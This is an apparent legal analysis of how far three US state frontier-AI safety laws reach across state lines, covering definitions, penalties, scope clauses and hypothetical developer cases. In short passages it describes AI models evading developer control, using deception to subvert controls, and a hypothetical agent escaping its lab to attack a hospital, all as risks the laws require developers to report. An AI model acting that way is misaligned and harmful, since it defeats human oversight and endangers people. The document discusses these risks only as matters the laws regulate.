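# The territorial scope of state AI safety laws and its effect on frontier developers

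## State frontier AI laws and the idea of territorial scope

State frontier AI laws are statutes that place safety and disclosure duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Three American states have enacted them. California passed the first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and Illinois in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, covers the same three states. Congress was still doing little to regulate AI that autumn, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

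A statute's territorial scope is the link to a place that a person, product or activity must have before the statute applies to it. This link is obvious for a factory or a restaurant but not for an AI model. A company headquartered in California may train a model in a Texas data center, store copies on servers in several other states, and sell access over the internet to customers in all fifty. Texas has no frontier AI law, but California, New York and Illinois do. Each of these three states has some connection to the model, because the company's staff work in California and its customers live in all three. Which of their laws govern the model depends on the territorial scope of each.

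Several states can regulate the same company at the same time, whereas a judge in a contract lawsuit would usually apply only one state's law. The duties in each of the three statutes apply in addition to any that other laws impose. A developer therefore has to work out which of the three laws apply to it, and to how much of its work.

The governors who signed these laws also hoped to influence AI policy beyond their own states. In his signing statement for SB 53, Gavin Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states and wrote of shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", according to *California’s SB 53*, an analysis by the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, furthered a push for a national framework that the states would build in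 place of Congress. Such statements don't give a law legal reach, but they do explain why the three statutes are so similar.

### The shared template

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian statute, contains the definitions that New York and Illinois later adopted almost word for word. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. It is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes to an earlier model, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages.

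A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so the status applies before any customer has seen the model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Companies that only use, license or host another firm's model, or build applications on it, are not frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

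None of these tests depends on place. Computing in Texas counts as much as computing in California, and the revenue test includes sales outside the state. A company therefore cannot leave the regulated class by moving its computers elsewhere. It could avoid a state's law only if it lacked a connection to that state.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, or its release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;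 or evading the control of its developer or user. None of the three laws covers ordinary harms from AI, such as biased hiring decisions or defamatory answers.

Only large frontier developers have the heaviest duty, which is to write, publish on their websites and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statutes list ten topics for it, including the capability thresholds that trigger concern, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer, not the legislature, sets the capability thresholds, and the state can penalize it for breaking its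 own framework. California's legislature noted in its findings that the major developers already published such documents voluntarily, though with uneven detail, so the penalties are the main change for those firms.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. These laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, except when access is mainly for development or evaluation. The basic report must include the release date, languages, output types, intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may include all this in the system card they already publish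 with a model.

Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The four kinds of incident are unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

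In all three states, the attorney general enforces these duties through civil lawsuits, and private citizens cannot sue for the penalties. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

The New York and Illinois laws are modeled on California's but differ from it in several ways. New York's RAISE Act requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, a phrase California's law lacks. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules, whereas DWT observes that California gave its agency no broad rulemaking authority. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but the RAISE Act has no such section. Only Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor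 every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden, 2026) describes this requirement as going significantly beyond the other two laws. California has since taken a different route toward auditing. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that set standards for AI auditors and create a state registry of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

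### Dates, penalties and New York's second text

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 19, 2025; replacement text March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

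SB 53 has no general start date, and GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a page on a bill-tracking site, explains that such California bills usually take effect on the January 1 after they pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes the transparency report due in 2027. A large developer's report must summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. A company that already complies with SB 53 will have a framework to draw on.

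The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the firms that would pay them. The $3 million maximum is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company that just crosses the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Fines for multiple violations can add up, and New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 for each day that a large developer fails to register, but nothing in the laws suggests that the legislatures intended fines alone to change behavior. Publicity and the risk of a lawsuit over a false statement probably matter more.

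New York's law was originally stricter. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 applied to "large developers", defined as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that it prohibited deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted by DWT. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless its entire text was replaced with that of California's law, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

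The compromise was a chapter amendment, a practice peculiar to New York in which the governor signs a bill as passed and the legislature then enacts the agreed changes in a separate bill. Hochul signed the original on December 19, 2025. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that both sides already expected a substantial rewrite along Californian lines. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that eight days before the signing, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws at odds with his policy of a light national standard. The second bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the 2025 article. It dropped the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former level, and moved the start date to January 1, 2027, but kept the 72-hour deadline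 for incident reports.

Levi and colleagues, writing in July 2026, still give New York's old figures, a $100 million computing-cost test and a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries. The replacement text contains neither figure and uses California's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. DWT describes fines "starting at $1 million", but the statute sets $1 million as the maximum for a first violation.

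The replacement left some territorial differences between the state laws. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Illinois uses similar wording only for its registration duty, and California has no such clause.

### Four questions about one state's reach

The Constitution gives Congress only certain listed powers and leaves the rest to the states, including the police power, which is the general authority to protect residents' health, safety and welfare. A state therefore needs no federal permission to regulate a dangerous product, although the Constitution and valid federal laws limit how it does so. Whether one of the three statutes binds a particular developer depends on four questions, which public argument about "state overreach" tends to conflate.

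Whom a statute covers depends on its wording. For example, if a company trains a frontier model in Texas and nobody develops, deploys or operates any part of it in New York, New York's RAISE Act does not apply to that model, however large the company is.

A state court's power over a firm, called personal jurisdiction, depends on the firm's own contacts with the state. Suppose a Texas developer posts a model's weights online for anyone to download, and a New Yorker runs the model in New York. The model may then be operating in New York, but the developer could still argue that a New York court cannot hear a case against it because it never sought business in the state.

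**Does the Constitution let the state regulate the conduct?** A state might forbid any firm with an office there to train a frontier model anywhere in the country without a state permit. A firm with a thousand employees in the state could hardly deny that the law covered it or that the local courts had jurisdiction over it, but it could argue that the state has no authority over training in Texas. That argument would rest mainly on the dormant Commerce Clause, the limit on state regulation of interstate commerce that courts infer from Congress's power over that commerce. None of the three laws goes nearly as far as this example.

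Preemption is the question of whether federal law displaces state law, and it does not depend on state borders. If Congress required developers to report safety incidents to a federal agency and barred the states from running their own reporting systems, California's reporting duty would no longer apply, even to a company that trained and sold its models entirely within California. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

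The effect of a developer's win depends on which of these points it wins on. If a judge finds that a model lies outside the statute, the case over that model ends and the law stands. A ruling that the court lacks personal jurisdiction protects one defendant in one state's courts. A constitutional ruling can stop the state from applying a provision to a whole category of conduct, though not necessarily the entire act, because all three statutes are severable and their remaining provisions survive if a court strikes one down. Preemption can remove a duty for every developer at once, and Congress can preempt a state law even if no court has found fault with it.

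## How each statute ties itself to the state

Because the three acts share most of their definitions and duties, much of the difference in whom they cover on paper comes from whether each has a territorial clause. New York has two, one for its whole act and one for registration.

### New York's clauses for models and for firms

The RAISE Act's general territorial clause is a single sentence in § 1425 of the General Business Law. In the New York State Senate's text, the act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". The word "only" makes the clause a limit on the act's scope, not a source of duties. The duties come from other sections, such as the framework duty in § 1421 and the incident-reporting duty in § 1422. Both apply to companies without mentioning New York.

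The act's scope clause covers models, while its duties fall on companies. The two are consistent if "frontier model" means, throughout the act, a frontier model with one of the listed links to New York. For example, a company might sell model A across the country and have trained model B in Texas, with no New York staff, only for its own use there. On this reading, the company must report an incident involving A to New York's regulator, but not one involving B. The regulator might argue that A brings the whole company under the act, including B, but the text gives that argument little support because § 1425 doesn't mention developers. No court has ruled on the question, since the act is not yet in force.

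New York's scope sentence is older than most of the act around it. Counsel Stack's *Scope* (2026), an entry in an online legal database, reproduces the December 2025 version, which has the same sentence in § 1424. Section 1425 was then the severability clause, as the New York State Senate's *Severability* (2025) confirms, so commentary from early 2026 may cite § 1424 for scope. The March 2026 rewrite followed California's text, which has no scope clause, so the drafters had to add New York's sentence back.

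The registration requirement in § 1428 has its own territorial clause, which depends on what the company does. A large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the state's new AI office before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in New York. Section 1425 uses nearly the same verbs but applies them to the model. A model may be "operating" in New York because a stranger runs a copy there, but a developer "operates" a model only by running it. Someone else's use of a model in New York could therefore bring the model under the act's general duties without requiring its developer to register, unless the developer had also developed or deployed it there.

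The disclosure statement lists the company's names, principal place of business, each New York office, significant owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The statement lists the principal place of business separately from any New York offices, so it plainly allows for registrants based elsewhere. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, likewise concludes that the location of a company's headquarters does not settle coverage by itself, and advises developers to record their New York connections in a memorandum.

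The same guide describes the registration duty as covering large frontier developers "operating in New York", which is looser than the statute. A retail group with shops all over New York could build and use a frontier model only in Asia. It would be operating in New York, but § 1428 would not require it to register because it would not be developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there.

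New York's office can settle some of these questions by rule, for example by defining "operating", because § 1429 lets it adopt rules to implement the act. It could not extend the act to models with no link to New York, because § 1425 excludes them and an agency cannot expand its own statute.

### Illinois's registration clause

Illinois's SB 315, enacted as Public Act 104-0538, has a territorial test only in Section 18, the registration section, and has no counterpart to § 1425. From the start of 2027, Section 18 requires a large frontier developer to keep a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State".

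Section 18 follows New York's § 1428 almost word for word, including the three contacts and the ownership thresholds, although Illinois requires annual renewal. The drafters almost certainly had New York's final text, since Governor Hochul had signed it three months earlier. They copied the registration section but omitted the scope section, and the act includes no explanation for the omission.

Every other duty in the Illinois act applies to "a frontier developer" or "a large frontier developer" with no mention of place. Section 15 requires the company with models A and B to report "any critical safety incident pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". Read literally, that includes an accident with B in Texas. Illinois's attorney general could argue that the legislature deliberately left "in this State" out of Section 15, since it included the phrase in Section 18. The company could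 reply that legislatures normally write laws for their own state and don't need to say so in each section. The outcome would depend on how courts interpret that kind of omission.

The dispute will matter more from 2028, when large developers must start hiring independent auditors. A company might readily register because it sells access to A in Illinois, but still object to an Illinois audit of its framework for a model it keeps in Texas. Its registration could count against it as evidence of a link to Illinois, but only a link through A. Smaller frontier developers, which don't have to register, have no territorial wording to rely on.

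Illinois deals with territory in one other provision, Section 35. It makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so cities such as Chicago cannot add their own rules. California's act similarly displaces local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but only those adopted on or after January 1, 2025. New York's article has no such provision.

### Penalties that do not match the duty

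In both New York and Illinois, the daily fine for failing to register is worded differently from the duty to register. New York's duty covers a large frontier developer that works with a frontier model wholly or partly in the state. The fine covers any person who "develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model in part in New York State". Read literally, the fine does not cover a company that does all of this work in New York. Both acts also define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but neither defines "large frontier model". The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified version of the section, has the same wording.

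Illinois's fine applies to a person who "develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model in this State", without specifying whether in whole or in part. A developer could therefore argue that partial activity in Illinois triggers the duty to register but not the fine. The argument is weak because the same sentence refers to a disclosure "as required by this Section", which points back to the wording of the duty, and because a company that develops a model partly in Illinois is still developing it there.

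Other errors in the two texts suggest haste rather than design. New York keeps internal-use risk reports confidential if companies make them under § 1421, but the duty to make them is in § 1422. The reference was probably copied from California's law, which puts the equivalent duty in the section corresponding to § 1421. Illinois exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public disclosure, but its whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably read "large frontier model" as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, and "in part" as including the whole.

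At $1,000 a day, a company that ignored the registration duty for a year would owe $365,000, plus its unpaid share of the regulator's costs. The attorney general might also seek the general penalty of up to $1 million by arguing that an unfiled disclosure statement is a document the act requires the company to transmit. When New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, a spokesperson declined to detail how the state would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

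### California's missing clause

Nothing in the definitions, duties or penalties of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer, a model or an incident to have any connection with California. The act does limit its own application, giving way to federal law that preempts it and to conflicting terms in a developer's contract with a federal agency, but none of its listed limits is geographic. It also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which helps the state in a close case but leaves unclear whether those purposes include safety outside California.

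A few other passages in the act bear on location, but none provides a test of where the act applies. The legislative findings mention the benefits of AI for "Californians and the California economy", but refer only to "the public" when discussing danger. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be any law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". The act does not limit this to Californian agencies, and for an emergency in Houston the appropriate one would presumably be in Texas.

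The whistleblower provisions that SB 53 added to the Labor Code come closest to a territorial link. An employee seeking an injunction against retaliation may file in the superior court of any county where the violation allegedly occurred or where the offending party "resides or transacts business". Superior courts are California's trial courts, so this rule implies that the defendant has some presence in the state. But it governs only where to file for this kind of injunction. Another provision lets a developer inform employees of their rights by posting a notice in "any workplace" it maintains, without limiting this to workplaces in California.

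An existing California law requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data when a system is "made publicly available to Californians for use". The official summary at the head of SB 53 describes that law, so the legislature had this wording available, but it didn't use the phrase to set SB 53's scope. The phrase would have fitted badly, because much of the act concerns what happens before release or without any release. It would have excluded models that a company used only internally, yet SB 53 requires large developers to assess that use and send the state summaries of the results.

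### What a drafter gains and loses

New York ties its act to the location of the model, which makes sense because the model is what might cause the harm. A company cannot escape the act by closing its New York office while it continues to offer the model there, and having a New York office doesn't bring all of a company's models under the act. But a model has no natural location, so the regulator has to prove that its weights, its engineers or its users put it in New York. The clause is also a poor fit for duties that concern the company as a whole, such as its internal governance.

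A test based on the firm is easier to apply. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first enacted, defined developers and deployers of AI systems as persons "doing business in this state". Payrolls, sales records and company registrations can prove that a firm does business there, and judges have long experience with the phrase. New York itself uses a similar test in its law on prices that algorithms set from customers' personal data, which covers any entity doing business in the state (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2025, *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect*).

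A firm-based test alone covers both too much and too little. It would cover the retail group with New York shops and an Asian model, but it might miss a developer that does no business in a state but publishes open weights that thousands of residents download. Colorado limited the first problem by protecting "consumers", defined as Colorado residents, so its act depended on who was affected as well as on where the company did business.

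Residents' use is the most natural basis for a consumer protection law, and California's training-data law is an example. It ties the statute to the people the state exists to protect, and a company can in principle control its exposure by not offering the product there. Drafters must still decide whether to cover people who live in the state or people who are physically in it. New York's social media warning-label law uses physical location. Under the New York State Senate's *Scope* (2026), conduct is wholly outside New York if the user is "physically located outside of New York", so the law covers a Florida teenager visiting Brooklyn but not a Brooklyn teenager on holiday in Florida. For frontier models, the larger drawback is that a test based on users does not reach a model that has none. Such a test would have undermined SB 53 for this reason.

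The warning-label law is one of a group of New York statutes whose reach depends on where conduct occurs. The New York State Senate's *Scope* (2025), the corresponding section of the state's child data law, covers "conduct that occurs in whole or in part in the state of New York". Conduct falls outside the law if the business collected the data while the user was outside New York, no part of the data's use occurred in the state, and the business does not use any data that it collected while the user was there. A company can check its conduct against those conditions. The RAISE Act also uses the words "in whole or in part" but has no such list, so a developer that wants to keep a model out of New York has to work out for itself what would be enough. Another *Scope* section (2026), in an article that takes effect on the same day as the RAISE Act, also covers conduct wholly or partly in New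 York without defining the phrase.

Texas's 2025 AI law, HB 149, applies to a person who meets any of three tests: promoting, advertising or conducting business in Texas; producing a product or service that Texas residents use; or developing or deploying an AI system in the state. This covers developers that a single test could miss, since an open-weight developer with no Texas business may still have a product that Texans use. The narrower tests are nearly redundant for a national company, which will almost automatically meet the broadest one. A company that wants to stay outside the law must avoid meeting any of them.

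Leaving out a territorial clause is the easiest choice for the drafter. It gives companies no wording to plan around and requires no proof of where a model is. But it leaves judges to decide how far the statute reaches, and they may read it more narrowly than the legislature wanted. California was better placed than Illinois to take that risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's connection to both companies is hardly in doubt. Illinois has no comparable concentration of frontier developers, and most of the companies it wants to audit will be able to argue that the relevant work takes place elsewhere.

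| Law or provision | What must have a link to the state | Wording of the link | What the wording governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, § 1425 | The model | "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State" | The whole act |
| RAISE Act, § 1428 | The developer's work with a model | "develop, deploy, or operate", wholly or partly in the state | Registration |
| SB 315, Section 18 | The developer's work with a model | Nearly identical to § 1428 | Registration |
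| SB 315, other sections | Not stated | None | Frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, audits, whistleblower rules |
| SB 53 | Not stated | None | The whole act |
| California training-data law | Availability to residents | "made publicly available to Californians for use" | Documentation of training data |
| New York child data law | Conduct, with a definition of what is wholly outside | "in whole or in part in the state of New York" | The whole article |
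| New York warning-label law | Conduct, judged by where the user is | Not "physically located outside of New York" | The whole article |
| New York algorithmic pricing law | The firm | Doing business in New York | Disclosure to customers |
| Colorado AI Act (2024 text) | The firm, with duties that protect residents | "doing business in this state" | Definitions of developer and deployer |
| Texas HB 149 | The firm, residents' use or the AI system | Any one of several listed connections | General applicability |

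## What developing, deploying or operating a model "in part" in a state covers

Whether New York's act covers a model, and whether a company must register in New York or Illinois, depends on whether a company develops, deploys or operates the model "in whole or in part" in the state. Of these three verbs, the statutes define only "deploy". Any one of the activities is enough, and a company can meet the test while doing most of its work elsewhere.

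Neither statute sets a minimum size for that part, although New York's sets minimums elsewhere. In the New York State Senate's text, a changed version of an existing model needs a new transparency report only if the developer has "substantially modified" it, and a risk is catastrophic only if the developer's work would "materially contribute" to the harm. The scope section has no such qualifier, which suggests that a small link to the state is enough. Commentary published on Granted AI, a website for grant seekers, interprets the December 2025 version of the scope sentence this way and warns that even "partial operational touchpoints" may trigger the act. A developer could reply that courts usually disregard trivial amounts, and that a section limiting the act to certain models would exclude almost nothing if one engineer's afternoon of work in New York were enough.

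### Developing a model in the state

The definition of a frontier developer gives the best clue to what "develop" means. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, so development must include training. Training covers more than the first long run, since the 10^26 count of computing power also includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for better answers). The count doesn't define "develop", but it would be odd to count reinforcement learning toward the threshold that makes a company a developer and then deny that it is development. A company that ran its main training in Texas and its reinforcement learning in Buffalo would almost certainly have developed the model partly in New York.

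Training a model in a New York data center is therefore enough to count as developing it in part in the state. It shouldn't matter who owns the machines, because a company that rents processors in New York from a cloud provider still trains its model on them. If the company splits one training run across sites in several states, the New York share is part of the development.

Storing a model in New York, such as keeping a backup copy of its weights on a server there, probably doesn't bring it under the act. The act's definition of catastrophic risk lists a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but the scope section mentions only developing, deploying and operating. A New York data center that runs a finished model for customers in Ohio isn't developing the model, but the model is plainly operating in New York.

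Research staff are a harder case than machines. Engineers in Manhattan might design a model, write the training code and start the run while every processor is in Texas. On a narrow reading, training happens where the processors are, so the engineers have developed nothing in New York. On a broader reading, they develop the model where they work. The broader reading seems stronger. Most people would say that a software team develops its product where it works, and the definition of a frontier developer includes someone who has "initiated" training, which the engineers do at their desks. Because "in part" sets no minimum amount of in-state work, the same reasoning would apply to a single researcher who works from home in Brooklyn for a lab in San Francisco.

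Some technical work may not count as developing a model. The definition of "deploy" excludes access whose main purpose is "developing or evaluating" the model. This wording implies that evaluating is separate from developing, so a New York team that only tests finished models might not be developing them. People who rate a model's answers do contribute to its training if the company feeds their ratings into reinforcement learning. A lab that hires New Yorkers for this work, even through a contractor, would struggle to deny that some of the development takes place in New York. Sales and legal staff don't develop the model, although they may use it.

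Outsiders can also change a model after its release. Suppose a New York hospital group downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on its own records. A person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The hospital group would use a tiny fraction of that, so it would not become a frontier developer. Its work shouldn't count as development by the original company either, because the computing rule counts later training that "the developer applies", and the company did none of the fine-tuning. National Law Review's guide is more cautious and advises closer assessment whenever a business fine-tunes or materially modifies a model.

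The tense of the verbs matters for a company that wants to leave the state. The registration section forbids a large developer to "develop" a model in New York without a filing, which concerns current work. A company that trained a model in Buffalo during 2026 and closed the site before January 1, 2027 would not have to register on that ground. The scope section, however, covers models that "are developed" in New York, which could mean models now in development there or models that were originally developed there. On the second meaning, a model developed in New York would remain in scope even if the company stopped offering and running it in the state.

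The act's exemptions support the view that it covers development in New York even if the developer never releases the model. Section 1426 exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic AI research, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. If the act covered only models offered to the public, a university that trained a model purely for research would have little need for an exemption. Because the exemption protects only institutions in New York, a Massachusetts university that let New Yorkers download its model would need some other argument that the act doesn't apply to it.

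The regulator may struggle to learn where a company trains its models. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, but their processors and research teams may be elsewhere. The disclosure statement must list a company's New York offices but doesn't have to list its data centers, and neither the transparency report nor the framework has to give a training location. Section 1429 lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, which could include training locations. The office must also publish a list of registered large developers, and the act requires it to withhold only their contact details.

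### Deploying a model in the state

Under the shared definition, deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party, but the definition doesn't specify where this happens. It could happen where the developer acts, such as at its office or on its servers, or where the third party gains access. The words "in part" make it unnecessary to choose. If a company in San Francisco opens an account for a customer in Queens, it has deployed the model partly in each place.

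A consumer app is the simplest example. The company makes the model available to the person in Queens for use. Whether she pays doesn't matter, because the definition doesn't mention a sale. A New York bank that buys access through an API (an application programming interface, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model) is an equally clear case.

Indirect access is less clear. A software company in Texas might buy API access, build the model into a scheduling product, and sell that product to dentists in Syracuse. The developer could argue that it made the model available only to its customer in Texas. The definition includes access for "combination with other software", which describes the sale to the Texas company, so that sale might be the only deployment. But "third party" isn't limited to the developer's direct customers, and the dentists use the model too. The state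 can also argue that the model is operating in Syracuse, whoever deployed it.

The developer is in a weaker position with a cloud provider that resells access to the model than with the software company. It supplies the model so that the provider can pass access on, and it presumably knows the provider sells nationally. But if the developer's contract bars sales to New York and the provider ignores this, the developer can reasonably say it didn't make the model available there.

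The definition fits a public download well. It covers making a model available for "modification" and "copying", which a person can do with published weights but hardly at all with a model behind an API, so the drafters must have had open-weight models in mind. A developer that posts weights without restriction makes them available to everyone with an internet connection, including people in New York. The text doesn't require the developer to aim at New York. A developer in Paris might object that it posted the weights once, in France, for nobody in particular, yet on this reading has deployed the model in every American state at once. That consequence may be unattractive, but the text allows it. Whether a developer aimed at New York matters much more to whether a New York court has jurisdiction over it.

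A company also does not make a model available in a state merely by failing to keep people there out. If a company refuses accounts to people in New York and one New Yorker gets in by disguising her location, the company did not make the model available to her there. It would still have to answer the argument that the model was operating in New York while she used it.

### Who or what is operating

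In New York's scope section the model must be "operating" in the state, whereas in the registration section the developer must "operate" it there. "Operating" requires only that the model be running. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the act as covering models "developed, deployed, or operated" in New York, and a reader might assume from "operated" that the developer must be the one running the model.

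The difference between deploying and operating a model matters most for open-weight models. If a student in Ithaca downloads a frontier model and runs it on rented processors in Buffalo, the model is operating in New York, even if a court decides that posting the weights abroad did not deploy it in New York. The developer must then meet the act's general duties, but it has to register only if posting the weights counts as deploying the model in the state.

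The developer of an open-weight model also cannot end this link by closing New York users' accounts, as a company that runs its model on its own servers could. It cannot recall the published weights, so the model keeps operating in New York for as long as anyone there runs a copy. The developer might argue that a copy the student has heavily altered is a different model, but the act doesn't specify how much change that would take. A court could also regard a single student's copy as too minor to matter.

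A company doesn't deploy a model by letting its own staff use it, since employees aren't third parties. The framework section also mentions a decision to "deploy" a model separately from a decision to "use it extensively internally". Suppose that 200 employees in Manhattan use an unreleased model that runs on servers in New Jersey. The act covers that model only if the company developed it partly in New York or if the model is operating there.

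The company could argue that a model operates where its servers are, and that the legislature must have meant something other than internal use by "operating", since the act regularly calls this activity "internal use". The state could answer that the employees type their requests and act on the answers in New York, so the model operates at least partly there. It could add that the act's rules on frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports address internal use. If only the location of the servers counted, a company could keep information about its internal use from New York's regulator by renting servers in New Jersey.

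The state probably has a somewhat better argument. If it wins, the company also has to register, because here the company itself operates the model. The same dispute could arise in Chicago under Illinois's registration section, which also covers a developer that "operates" a model partly in the state.

The word is also hard to apply to AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act, for example by running commands or filling in forms on other computers. Suppose a logistics company in Ohio uses an agent whose model runs in Virginia, and the agent logs in to a supplier's computer in Rochester and runs commands there to change an order. The commands then run in a different state from both the model and the customer.

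On one reading, the model operates only where its weights are, and the Rochester computer merely receives messages, as it would from a human clerk in Ohio. On another, an agent's work consists of its actions, so the model operates partly wherever they take effect. The second reading fits the words "in part". It also fits the act's purpose, because the catastrophic risks the act covers include autonomous cyberattacks, whose victims may be far from the model's servers. But agents that browse the web contact computers in many states while doing ordinary tasks, so on the second reading almost every frontier model that powers them would be operating in New York, and the scope section would exclude very little.

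The registration section weighs against counting an agent's unplanned visit to a New York computer as operating a model in the state. A large developer must file before it operates a model there. If such a visit counted, a developer that had not filed would break the law as soon as its agent reached a computer in Rochester, possibly without knowing that the agent had been there. A court would more likely decide that a developer operates a model in New York only if it chooses to.

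The scope section is harder to limit in that way because it concerns the model, not the developer's choices. An agent might escape its developer's control in a Tennessee lab and attack a hospital in New York City. If the attack means that the model is operating in New York, the developer may owe the state an incident report within 72 hours, although it owed the state nothing the day before. That would make sense for incident reports, since New York has an obvious interest in the attack. It makes less sense for the framework, which is supposed to be in place before anything goes wrong, but the scope section doesn't separate the two duties.

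Agreeing to a safety test in New York could bring a company's model under the act even if the company has no other link to the state. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul has opened the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems independently. A company that lends the center a model hasn't deployed it, because the definition of "deploy" excludes access mainly for evaluation. But the exclusion applies only to "deploy", so if the center ran the model on its own machines, the model would be operating in New York. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, and the state's AI office could probably prevent it with a rule.

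### Five cases under the three laws

The table applies these readings to five hypothetical companies in 2027. Each has trained a frontier model and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Unless the table says otherwise, everything relevant about a company is located outside the three states. "As written" marks duties that have no territorial wording. The text of these duties covers the company wherever it is, although a court might still require some link to the state. The table does not address whether a court would have power over the company or whether the Constitution would allow the state to regulate it.

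| Company | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 53 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells API access to customers in all fifty states | Applies, and the company must register because it deploys the model in New York | Applies, and the company must register | Applies |
| Publishes open weights from abroad and has no US office | Probably applies if anyone runs a copy in New York; the company must register if posting the weights counts as deploying there | The company must register if posting the weights counts as deploying there; other duties apply as written, with downloads as the only link | Applies as written, with downloads as the only link |
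| Trains and uses a model only inside Tennessee | Does not apply | No need to register; other duties apply as written, with no link to Illinois | Applies as written, with no link to California |
| Does the main training in Texas and the final training with a New York team, and has not released the model | Applies, and the company must register because it develops the model partly in New York | No need to register; other duties apply as written, with no link to Illinois | Applies as written, with no link to California |
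| Refuses New York customers but sells elsewhere, including through a national reseller | Probably applies if the reseller has New York customers; the company must register if it deploys the model through the reseller | Applies, and the company must register | Applies |

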